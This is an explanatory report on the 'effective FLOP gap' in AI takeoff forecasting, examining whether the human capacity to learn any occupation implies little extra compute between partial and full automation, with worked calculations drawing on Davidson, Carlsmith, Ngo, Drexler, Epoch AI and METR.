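# Does the human ability to learn any job show that general AI needs little extra compute?

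## The compute gap between partial and full automation

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on how much more computing power developers would need to get from systems that can do some paid work to systems that can do nearly all of it. Someone with an ordinary brain can become a plumber, an accountant or a surgeon after training that is short compared with the years of general learning before it. By one argument, this means that a machine that learned as well as a person could go from its first few occupations to almost all of them with little extra computing power.

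### Training compute and effective compute

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly running a large mathematical model on examples and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. They measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, and it far exceeds the compute needed to use the finished system once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier, ResNet-152, which uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 (a 1 followed by nineteen zeros) to train. Forecasters compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten, so training ResNet-152 took about nine OOMs more compute than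 using it once.

A count of raw operations doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, the developer gains as much as if the hardware had doubled. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by a measure of software quality. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) sets that measure at one for 2020 algorithms, so a FLOP spent with 2025 software might count as ten. This convention treats every advance in algorithms as a reduction in the compute needed, which is a poor description of a really new way of learning.

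### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy centers on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20 percent of them. He admits that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. A starting point of 5 percent could reflect a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

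In this definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes much of the work in manual trades, though not the physical movements themselves. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include making sense of what he sees and hears, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next.

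The percentages weight each task by the share of total 2020 earnings that people made while doing it, counting each person's hours on the task times their hourly pay. World output was then about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half went to labour, so 20 percent of tasks corresponds to something like $10 trillion a year.

AI can "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the necessary engineering and rearrange the work, and if they could finish within a year by making it a priority. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. Automating a task requires enough chips to run copies of the AI in place of every worker who does it.

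Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) tied progress in AI to the growth of computer hardware. In the image, human abilities form a landscape where height represents difficulty for computers, and a rising tide represents what computers can do. Arithmetic was submerged long ago, while science and art are on high ground. Davidson adds that the area of each region should be proportional to its economic value. The gap is then the further rise in effective compute needed to flood the whole map once a fifth of it is under water. The argument from human learning amounts to a claim that the land above a certain height is nearly flat, so a small further rise would cover it.

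### From compute to calendar time

Dividing the gap by the speed of crossing it gives a length of time:

time to cross = gap in OOMs / growth of effective compute in OOMs per year

Effective compute in the largest training run equals the money spent, times the FLOP that each dollar buys, times the software multiplier, so its growth rate in OOMs is the sum of the growth rates of those three factors. Davidson's simple calculation in 2023 had effective compute growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year on average, which would close a gap of 4 OOMs in about eight years. More recent rates are faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that tests AI systems, assumes fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency and 2.6-fold growth in compute as of January 2026. Together that is a factor of 13, or about 1.1 OOMs, a year,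 which would close the same gap in a little over three and a half years.

This arithmetic leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, which would speed up progress across the gap. Davidson included that feedback in a simulation of the economy, and with his best-guess inputs, crossing the gap took about five years. Across many runs with varied inputs, the median was about three years, the 10th percentile was 0.8 years, and the 90th was 12.5 years.

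The width of the gap matters because it largely determines how much warning the world gets before full automation. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, which use the same framework, a gap of 1 OOM takes half a year to cross with growth of 2 OOMs a year, while a gap of 8 OOMs takes sixteen years with growth of 0.5 OOMs a year. In the narrow case, the first very large economic effects come only months before AI can do everything, so governments have little time to respond and researchers have little time to study systems that resemble the final ones. But if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a narrow gap also means that AI reaches the 20 percent mark later. Partly capable systems then do less to speed up research, so full automation arrives later too.

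### How wide Davidson thought the gap was

Davidson's best guess is that the gap is about 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he would not be surprised by 1 or 8. In his central scenario, AI can perform 20 percent of tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36. He ranks the gap second among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, behind the compute needed for full automation.

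Davidson's estimate of the gap depends on how much compute full automation would take with 2020 algorithms. If it would take only 1e30 FLOP, his estimate falls to 2 or 3 OOMs; at 1e38 or more, it rises to 5 or 6. The low estimate is mostly due to how much compute partial automation would itself need. The largest training run as of July 2022 had used about 3e24 FLOP, and Davidson doubted that even 1e27 would be enough for 20 percent of tasks, which leaves about three OOMs between that and 1e30. The high estimate is larger because he thinks the hardest tasks probably need training in which each lesson spans a long stretch of activity, while systems trained on short stretches could still do a lot of valuable work.

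The estimate draws on eight considerations, each with a subjective weight. Three are the cost of the end point, the limits of existing AI and the length of training episodes. Two more are how performance grows with compute within one field and how it differs between fields. Another two extrapolate from brain size, one across animal species and the other from test scores among humans, which is a different argument from the one about learning jobs. The last concerns practical obstacles to automating part of a job.

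The evidence from single fields relies on rough inputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them. He reduced the resulting 5 OOMs to 4 because later training methods use compute more efficiently. His estimate for the board game Go uses measurements. About 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's Go program. Covering that range therefore takes between four and nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. The Go estimate rests on firmer data, but it comes from only one game.

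The argument from human learning does not appear by name among the eight. The closest is a remark under practical obstacles that AI may become able to do most high-level tasks at about the same time, because they require similar capabilities or share subtasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy case in which there are 100 basic tasks and every job consists of 90 of them. Handing work between people and machines is so awkward that AI is useless in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the basic tasks one by one in random order, a typical job gains nothing until AI has mastered about 89 of the 100. Partial automation then arrives in every job at nearly the same time, and full automation follows soon after.

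The ability to learn unfamiliar work could be one of those shared capabilities, and a powerful one. But the result in the toy case arises because jobs overlap and are hard to divide, so it would hold even without this ability, for a machine that needed a lot of compute to learn each basic task separately.

### What later models use instead

Some later forecasts have kept Davidson's parameter, including *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy under automation from the research institute Epoch AI. Users set the gap as a fraction of the distance, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5e25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate) and the requirement for full automation (about 3e36 FLOP by default). The default fraction of 0.55 gives a gap of roughly 6 OOMs, and the permitted range of 0.4 to 0.8 gives about 4 to 9. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in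 effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Epoch AI describes its evidence for the fraction as weak.

METR's model covers only AI research and development, and it doesn't specify a separate gap between partial and full automation. The automated share of the work follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and a parameter called automation velocity sets how steep the curve is. METR assumes that going from 50 to 73 percent takes between about 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. On the same curve, going from 20 to 99 percent takes between 4 and 11 OOMs, compared with Davidson's 4. Much of that increase is needed near the end, where the curve flattens. To be conservative, METR chose a curve that never quite reaches 100 percent.

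*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also covers only AI research, but it uses task length in place of the compute gap. It compares how long tasks take people with the length of task that AI can handle, called its time horizon. The paper's main assumption is that each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies costs rather than takeoff, finds that moving from partial to full automation of a single task can cost orders of magnitude more than the partial automation did, because extra accuracy becomes steadily more expensive. These costs widen the gap by making the last part of a job hard to automate, whereas Davidson's practical obstacles narrow it by making the first part hard. Both effects could be real, since the obstacles concern how work is organised and the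 costs concern how reliable the system is.

### How much computation a human learner uses

Neither Epoch AI nor METR bases its number on how people learn jobs. Doing so requires an estimate of how many FLOP human learning takes. The usual starting point is the study by Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance. His main method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in adequate detail. Other methods scale up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, or calculate an upper limit from the brain's energy use.

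Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He finds estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is required below 10 percent. These are estimates of how much compute would suffice, not of how many operations the brain literally performs.

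Lifetime compute is the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. A year has about 30 million seconds, so a thirty-year-old has lived for about 1e9 seconds. At 1e15 FLOP per second, that gives 1e24 FLOP, the common median figure. Using eighteen years instead, or nearly 6e8 seconds, would hardly change such a rough estimate. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's FLOP per second gives a lifetime total between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP, which excludes whatever evolution contributed before birth.

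The largest AI training run as of July 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, by Davidson's count. That was already more than the median estimate of human lifetime compute, yet the resulting system could not have learned a trade. Lifetime compute is an estimate of how much compute learning takes with the brain's methods, so it is a poor guide to how much AI developers need with the methods they have.

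## The view that a general learner makes breadth cheap

The gap between partial and full automation is a ratio, so uncertainty about total lifetime compute matters less than how a lifetime's learning divides between general skills and a particular job. Someone who trains as an accountant at 25 has spent 25 years learning to see, talk, read, count and get along with other people, and then learns accountancy in a few more. People who think breadth takes little extra compute expect a machine's training to divide in a similar way. Developers might need an enormous amount of compute to build the first system that learns work as an adult does, but would need little more to teach it another occupation.

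### From Adam Smith to Nils Nilsson

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people in very different occupations start out much alike. In the second chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (Econlib, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*), he compares a philosopher with a common street porter. He says that for their first six or eight years the two were perhaps very similar, and neither their parents nor their playmates could see any remarkable difference. After they took up different work, habit, custom and education made them different. Smith thought the two men differed by nature less than half as much as a mastiff and a greyhound do.

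Smith's claim is about children, and it doesn't say how much training the porter would need to change jobs at forty. An example from Smith's lectures, given in a note by the text's editor, suggests that he could need a lot even to move between similar trades. A country blacksmith who isn't used to making nails makes three or four hundred bad ones a day, while a boy who is used to it easily makes two thousand much better ones. This fits Smith's belief in the power of habit, but it also means that the blacksmith still had most of nail-making to learn, despite his experience with hot iron. The editor adds that Smith partly ignored and partly denied the advantage of giving people work that suits their age, size or strength.

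The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a machine that starts out like Smith's children. He guessed that a program of about 1e9 binary digits could pass for a person in conversation. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day would need about fifty years to write it, if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

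Turing didn't expect the first child program to be good. He thought experimenters would have to try many, in a process like evolution but faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. He had tried teaching one such machine himself, with limited success. If a child's brain has more built-in mechanism than he hoped, finding the child program could take far more compute than educating it.

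Turing had also remarked that one universal machine can replace a different machine for every job, because the "office work" of programming it takes the place of the engineering (quoted in Nilsson, 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides). A single machine can then do many jobs, but somebody still has to write a program for each one. Breadth takes little extra work only if the machine can learn the jobs itself.

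In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, set the field the goal of building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs humans perform (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). He also wanted to replace Turing's conversation test with an employment test. An AI would pass if it could perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs it could do would measure progress (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). Davidson later used a similar scale but weighted tasks by earnings. Nilsson's slides draw on a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including proofreader, roofer's helper, paralegal and marriage counsellor.

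The AI of that period was far from educable. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move it into insurance or call-centre support, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to operating on a person's brain whenever the person meets a new kind of task. Their first requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, is that no one should have to reprogram the system for a new task.

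### Ngo's argument from generalisation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the fullest version of the argument in 2020. He distinguishes two ways of getting AI to do many things. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task, much as engineers had to design a specific way to apply electricity to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo treats these as the ends of a spectrum, since work can be divided into tasks in many ways. For example, a program that learns a board game by playing itself and then plays humans has arguably changed tasks, but only slightly.

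His evidence from machines is GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. It achieved the best results of its time on many other language tasks without being trained for them. Earlier language systems had scored well only on tasks they had trained for. This shows that broad skills can come from a single data-rich task, but the skills and tests were all closely tied to written language, and most jobs are further from the training data than those tests were.

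Ngo relies more heavily on the human case. Evolution gave people fast learning, perception, control of movement and social skills. During childhood, people refine those skills and learn language and a great deal about modern society. Almost none of this learning is on the tasks that adults do for pay, so adults can do those tasks well only by reusing skills and knowledge they already have. Ngo puts particular weight on abstraction, the ability to find structure that different situations share, because it lets people avoid learning about each situation separately. They can then communicate what they find to others.

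Ngo chooses the chief executive of a company as his hard case. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the industry, the firm's size and culture, its competitors, the government and how all of them may change. He argues that developers could hardly simulate all of this to generate training data. There are also too few existing chief executives for an AI to learn the job from them, since reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. Yet people become good chief executives with "little further training", even though their ancestors evolved in a very different world. Ngo thinks the same is true of entrepreneurs, policymakers and the scientists who change their fields.

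Ngo concludes that developers should train AI on other tasks with plentiful data, even if those tasks are nothing like running a company. For example, a system might learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and gain planning and learning skills that let it adapt quickly to real work. He expects this to produce capable AI chief executives well before training on the job itself could. He doubts Eric Drexler's view that the task-based approach will scale up to superhuman performance across a range of complex tasks.

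One possible weakness is that general intelligence may have depended on something peculiar to human history, such as a social arms race in which people had to outwit each other. Ngo replies that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial training environments. Quantum effects in neurons would be very hard to simulate, but he doubts that intelligence depends on them, because the brain is too messy for effects at that scale to matter. These replies make it plausible that a general learner is possible, but they don't show how much compute developers would need to recreate the conditions.

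The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "little further training." Most people who run large companies first spend decades in business, which is short compared with evolution but may not be short compared with a childhood. Chief executives and leading scientists are unusual people, so their careers are weaker evidence of what an ordinary brain can learn than the careers of plumbers and accountants are.

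Ngo did not put a number on the gap. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Filan asked him what general intelligence means, and he offered three angles: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from only a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thinks these are connected, because a system with a narrow task can rely on memorised rules, while long tasks, varied tasks and scarce data all force it to do more with less. He was much less definite about timing. He expected a noticeable ramp-up before AGI but found it hard to say whether it would last more than a couple of years. The claim about compute is therefore a further inference from his argument and requires some extra assumptions.

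### The premises and five assumptions

Written out for the effective FLOP gap, the argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution and childhood give people general skills, which they acquire almost entirely on tasks unlike modern paid work.
2. With those skills, an adult with an ordinary brain can become competent in almost any occupation after fairly short training.
3. Developers can give a machine comparable skills by training it on tasks with plentiful data.
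4. A machine that can do the first 20 percent of cognitive tasks already has these skills.
5. Therefore, it can learn the rest for a small multiple of the compute it has already used.

This assumes that the AI at the start of the gap is the same kind of learner as the AI at the end, which might be false. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that bundles together the best narrow programs. The bundle is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and it can't necessarily transfer what it learns in one field to another. If something like this did the first fifth of the world's cognitive work, developers would still have to build the general learner. Ngo's own view fits poorly with premise 4, because he thinks task-based training could automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, given the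 right data.

A second assumption is that occupations take similar amounts of training to learn. The human evidence shows that some human can learn each job, which could be true even if some jobs took a few weeks and others ten years. Ngo notes that developers can collect a lot of data on driving but not on running a company, which is a reason to expect large differences for machines too.

The know-how also has to be teachable. Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so a child learning a poem this way would have to be punished many times. He therefore wanted a machine that could take instructions in language. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education can succeed without the usual senses as long as teacher and pupil can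 communicate in both directions. This works only for what the teacher can communicate, which may leave out much of a skilled worker's practice.

This view also assumes that skills don't interfere with each other. People show that one brain can learn any job, which is weaker than showing that one brain can retain the skills for every job. MIRI proposes a vocational exam for each important occupation and doubts that any single human could pass a long list of them. It thinks many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they spent a lifetime training each skill, which no one can do for more than one or two. MIRI expects a machine to overcome this limit with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep. Better memory might reduce interference. Faster thinking would shorten the training without reducing the number of operations, so it wouldn't change the compute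 gap.

Finally, the machine has to learn as efficiently as a person. A system that needs a million worked examples to learn what an apprentice learns from fifty may be unable to learn jobs that lack that many examples, even if it could learn any job in principle.

### A sum with equal costs

The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses round numbers. Suppose training a base learner, equivalent to a generally educated adult, takes 1e24 FLOP, the common median figure for human lifetime compute. Training for an occupation takes two years at 2,000 hours a year, or about 1.4e7 seconds, which at 1e15 FLOP per second comes to about 1.4e22 FLOP. Suppose also that the economy consists of 1,000 occupations of equal economic weight, so AI reaches the start point of the gap when it has learned 200 of them.

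start point: 1e24 + (200 × 1.44e22) ≈ 3.9e24 FLOP

end point: 1e24 + (1,000 × 1.44e22) ≈ 1.5e25 FLOP

The end point needs about 4 times as much compute as the start point, a gap of 0.6 OOMs. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs. At the growth rate METR assumes, the world would cross the smaller gap in six to seven months and the larger one in more than three and a half years.

Carlsmith's wide uncertainty about the brain's speed doesn't affect this ratio, because a different speed would change the compute for the base and for every occupation by the same factor. The ratio depends only on the lengths of time and the number of occupations.

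It would be easy to conclude that the gap is small because learning a job is cheap compared with growing up. Each occupation does cost only 1.4 percent as much as the base. But a thousand of them together cost more than fourteen times as much as the base, so nearly all the compute at the end point goes on occupational training. The small gap has a different cause. Write B for the cost of the base, N for the number of occupations and c for the cost of learning each one. Then:

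gap = (B + Nc) / (B + 0.2Nc)

Learning a fifth of the occupations takes B + Nc/5 in compute, and learning all of them takes B + Nc. Five times the first total is 5B + Nc, which is more than the second, so the gap is less than a factor of 5, or 0.7 OOMs, whatever the values of B, N and c. The compute spent on the occupations themselves grows fivefold, but both totals include the same base B, which lowers the ratio. If the start point were 5 percent instead of 20, the limit would be a factor of 20, or 1.3 OOMs.

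The table keeps the base at 1e24 FLOP and varies the cost of learning an occupation.

| Cost per occupation (FLOP) | Total at 200 occupations | Total at 1,000 occupations | Ratio | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44e21 | 1.3e24 | 2.4e24 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.44e22 | 3.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.44e23 | 3.0e25 | 1.5e26 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.44e24 | 2.9e26 | 1.4e27 | just under 5 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the machine needs a hundred times as much compute as a person to learn each job. The total compute for full automation rises almost a hundredfold, but the gap hardly changes. Poor learning efficiency delays both ends of the gap, and it widens the gap only if the machine is worse at learning some jobs than others. The assumption of human efficiency therefore matters less to the width of the gap than it first appears, though it matters a lot to when AI reaches it. The second row's total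 of 1.5e25 FLOP is smaller than Epoch AI's figure of 5e25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. If developers had had methods as efficient as the brain's, that run would have been enough to learn all 1,000 occupations.

No choice of inputs can bring this calculation near 4 OOMs, so anyone who accepts both the human analogy and Davidson's estimate has to give up another assumption. The ceiling would disappear if some occupations took more training than others, because the easiest 200 could then account for much less than a fifth of the total. It would also disappear if a different kind of learner did the early work. If a collection of narrow programs that took 1e22 FLOP in total could do the first fifth of the work, and the rest required the general learner at 1.5e25 FLOP, the gap would be a factor of about 1,500, or 3.2 OOMs.

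### Copying a trained system

A single system doesn't have to learn everything, although the sum so far adds all the training together as if it did. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as a system or a collection of systems that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers could train the base learner once, copy it a thousand times and teach each copy one occupation.

Davidson measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run. If the base and one occupation count as a single run, the largest run would be 1.014e24 FLOP, only 1.4 percent more than the base alone. The last 800 occupations add more runs without making any of them larger, so the largest run would be the same size at both ends of the gap, and by this measure the gap disappears. Skills cannot interfere with each other, because each copy learns only one occupation.

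All the runs together still take 1.5e25 FLOP, the same as before. Davidson's measure works well when capability comes from one very large run, but it would understate the compute needed for automation that came from a thousand modest runs. A company that had automated the first 200 occupations would need about three times as much compute again to add the other 800. That is a substantial increase, but much easier to manage than a ten-thousandfold one, and the company could spread the runs over separate computers and automate the most profitable occupations first.

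Machines also have the advantage that they can be copied. Every new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning, whereas a duplicate of a trained AI has all the original's skills and knowledge. Ngo expects the compute for a duplicate to cost many times less than the original training. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a chip that performed about 1e14 FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour, so ten of them could match the median estimate for a brain at about $10 an hour. At that rate, 4,000 hours of occupational training would cost $40,000, and training for all 1,000 occupations would cost $40 million. These figures assume that the AI learns as efficiently as a person. With the hundredfold handicap in the last row of the table, the total would be $4 billion.

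Ngo points out that duplicating a system multiplies what it can already do but doesn't by itself extend its range of tasks. For example, copying a system that can only do accounting doesn't produce one that can do plumbing. He expects that sufficiently general systems would divide hard problems among different copies, and that they would learn from each other's discoveries as people do. One copy per occupation may not be enough for work that cuts across occupations. A chief executive who consults a lawyer, an engineer and an accountant still has to understand each answer well enough to weigh it against the others.

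### A limit on difficulty doesn't make the range narrow

The human analogy also supports the claim that there is a limit to how hard any job can be. People do every existing job with brains of roughly the same size, so no job can demand more than such a brain can supply. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model what happens to wages with and without such a limit. They treat human work as many small tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that technology automates the simpler ones first. If complexity has an upper bound, automation eventually covers every task and wages collapse. If the distribution has a thick enough tail of ever more complex tasks, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever.

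An upper bound of this kind limits where the gap ends but doesn't determine how wide it is. Davidson's central scenario already has such a bound, with full automation at 1e36 effective FLOP. With that bound fixed, the gap would be 1 order of magnitude if AI could do a fifth of tasks at 1e35, and 8 if it could do them at 1e28. The human evidence doesn't show where the gap starts, because people can't use a smaller brain for easier work. A proofreader and a chief executive have brains of about the same size, but a machine that only had to proofread might need far less compute than one that had to run a company.

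## The view that each field of work has its own price

People who expect a wide gap between partial and full automation think that developers make AI competent in one field at a time, and that some fields take far more compute than others.

### Competence without learning

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) separates two meanings of the word "intelligent". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert for what the expert can already do. Learning ability and expertise usually go together in people, but an expert whom a drug had left unable to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Separating the two is standard practice in software, where each released version of an AI system can be fixed and no longer learn. Developers can collect experience from many copies at once, use it to train an improved version elsewhere, and distribute that version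 as a download.

Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He treats this ability as one more service that software can provide, "a general capacity to develop services", and notes that building a new capability need not change the system that builds it. He expects translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from largely distinct systems, each using narrower systems.

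Drexler gave no figure for the compute involved, and his picture is consistent with either a narrow or a wide gap. The system that develops new services might take a lot of compute to build but little to use. It would then be much like Ngo's general learner, except that it would store each skill in a separate product. Alternatively, each service might need its own large training run.

If every occupation needed the same amount of training compute, the gap would stay within the earlier limit of a factor of five even with separate training runs, so a wide gap requires unequal amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 occupations of equal economic value need between 1e21 and 1e26 FLOP each, with 200 of them in each factor of ten. The 200 that need the least then take about 8e23 FLOP in total, and all 1,000 take about 9e27. That gap of 4 OOMs matches Davidson's best guess. Adding a shared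 base of 1e24 FLOP, the earlier figure for a generally educated adult, narrows it only to 3.7 OOMs. If developers copied the base and taught each copy one job, their largest single run would grow by only about 2 OOMs, from about 1e24 FLOP to about 1e26.

Human training times don't vary nearly this much. If the easiest job took one day to learn, one that took 100,000 times as long would take 274 years. Anyone who thinks occupations differ by a factor of 100,000 therefore has to explain why they differ so much more for machines than for people.

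### Why some work costs machines more

Davidson gives several reasons in the *Takeoff speeds report* why some tasks are easier for AI than others. AI has an advantage at tasks that resemble its original training, such as predicting text, and at tasks with many recorded demonstrations or a lot of human feedback. It also has an advantage where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, because it can practise without a human marking its work. Physical skills are harder if the system has to learn them in a simulator and then use them in the real world. Some tasks, such as driving, also require much higher reliability than drafting an email, where the result can be useful even with a mistake in it.

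The length of each lesson may matter most for compute. At the same rate of computation, a lesson of one month takes about 260,000 times as much arithmetic as a lesson of ten seconds, a difference of more than 5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he thought the usefulness of the concept was debatable, and because he didn't know whether early and late systems would train on such different lessons.

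Some items on his list aren't compute requirements. A machine never gets bored or needs sleep, which makes it better at some jobs but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it. A field with few examples may need years of record-keeping or experiments, and extra compute might not replace that work.

To quantify the differences between fields, Davidson used projections by the researcher Lukas Finnveden of how larger successors to GPT-3 would score on a set of language tests. On a straight-line projection, about 4 OOMs of compute separated the first test on which models would pass 90 percent from the last, and on an S-shaped curve, about 5. Both projections left out the test on which models did worst. They included one that closely resembled GPT-3's own training, and removing it lowered the estimate to about 4. Davidson subtracted 1 OOM because newer training methods used compute more efficiently.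 He then added 2 because researchers had partly chosen the tests to suit the models of the time, whereas paid work is more varied and isn't all language. That gave him a best guess of 5 OOMs.

His other comparison is between two programs of similar size. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, had 139 million adjustable parameters and took about 2e23 FLOP to train. The language model GPT-1 had 117 million and took about 1e19, about 4 OOMs less. Davidson attributed the difference partly to longer lessons and noisier data, and partly to AlphaStar's practice against a league of opponents. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, this difference could add to the one between language tasks. He concluded that the gap was probably more than 3 OOMs, with 5 as a tentative best guess and 8 plausible. His overall estimate was still 4, because other evidence, especially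 on brain size, gave lower figures.

These comparisons are dated. GPT-1 came out in 2018 and AlphaStar in 2019, and developers now commonly train one model on text and then by reinforcement learning. The two programs were also similar only in size. AlphaStar could beat nearly all human players, while GPT-1 couldn't have done any job, so the 4 OOMs don't measure the difference in compute needed for two equally useful skills.

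The language tests have a different weakness as evidence that each field needs its own compute. They track a single general model as it grows, and developers didn't spend compute on each test separately. OpenAI also tested GPT-3 mostly with few or no worked examples, without first training it for each test. With that training, a model might have passed the hardest tests with much less compute. Still, the results show that one general system can become useful at different tasks at very different sizes, which is enough to widen the gap if further training doesn't help much.

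### The limits of comparisons with people

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer thought Davidson might have underestimated the gap, which is defined as the distance between the useful tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. AI had already passed the whole human range in some fields and not yet entered it in others, so the distance from a weak human player to a champion is weak evidence about the distance between fields. In Go, that distance may even overstate the useful range, since only the very best players can make a living from the game. Davidson had noticed this too, and calculated that starting just below professional level would cut his Go estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

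Davidson had also extrapolated from differences in intelligence among people. On his reading of the research, a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making an AI model ten times larger takes about 24 such increases, which would add around 110 points. He thought a rise in IQ from 45 to 155 would be enough to go from doing under a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them. If training compute grows with the square of model size, the gap is 2 orders of magnitude, and with other assumptions he got as little as 0.5. He admitted this approach has a serious problem, because a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers but a person with an IQ of 45 can't do it in their head.

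The reviewer accepted the IQ calculation only as a lower bound. On a chart of every task, with the IQ a person needs for it along the bottom and its difficulty for machines, relative to people, up the side, Davidson's calculation measures only the distance from left to right. Full automation has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, which is further, so the lower bound could be far below the true figure. The reviewer also objected to averaging several lower bounds, because the largest already rules out anything smaller. If only the largest counted, the low figures from brain size would not affect the estimate, and the comparisons between fields would largely determine it.

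The reviewer argued that if a primate's brain could grow, it would probably overtake people at almost everything within about a twofold range of brain size, because all primate brains have a similar architecture. AI has a different architecture, so it will probably become useful in many fields well before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer called this argument plausible but not conclusive. An AI could become so capable in some fields that it made up for its weaknesses in others, much as people's ingenuity makes up for their being slower than cheetahs.

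The same reasoning extends to learning a job, although the reviewer didn't take it that far. Trainee nurses, electricians and lawyers have the same kind of brain and spent their first eighteen years in broadly similar ways. If their jobs take similar amounts of time to learn, this shared starting point may be why. One of those jobs might be trivial for a machine with a different design, and another nearly impossible. Also, work that no ordinary adult could learn within a few years would rarely have become a common occupation, so existing jobs leave out much of what is hardest for people to learn, but not necessarily what is hardest for machines.

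This objection weakens the inference from people to machines, but it doesn't show that machines need very different amounts of compute for different fields. A model trained on human writing picks up much of an educated adult's background knowledge, which could make its pattern of strengths more like a person's. The reviewer saw a good chance that the transition would be much faster than Davidson predicted, because a new algorithmic idea might bring full automation within a few years. The reviewer expected a wider gap mainly if no such idea emerged.

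### The dispute over human generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in December 2025 and denied that people are general learners. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence made no sense because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his reasoning at more length. He argued that people can only consider problems they can imagine, so they never notice the ones they can't. He gave chess as an example of human weakness, since people lack the memory and speed to search many possible continuations, but said that robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

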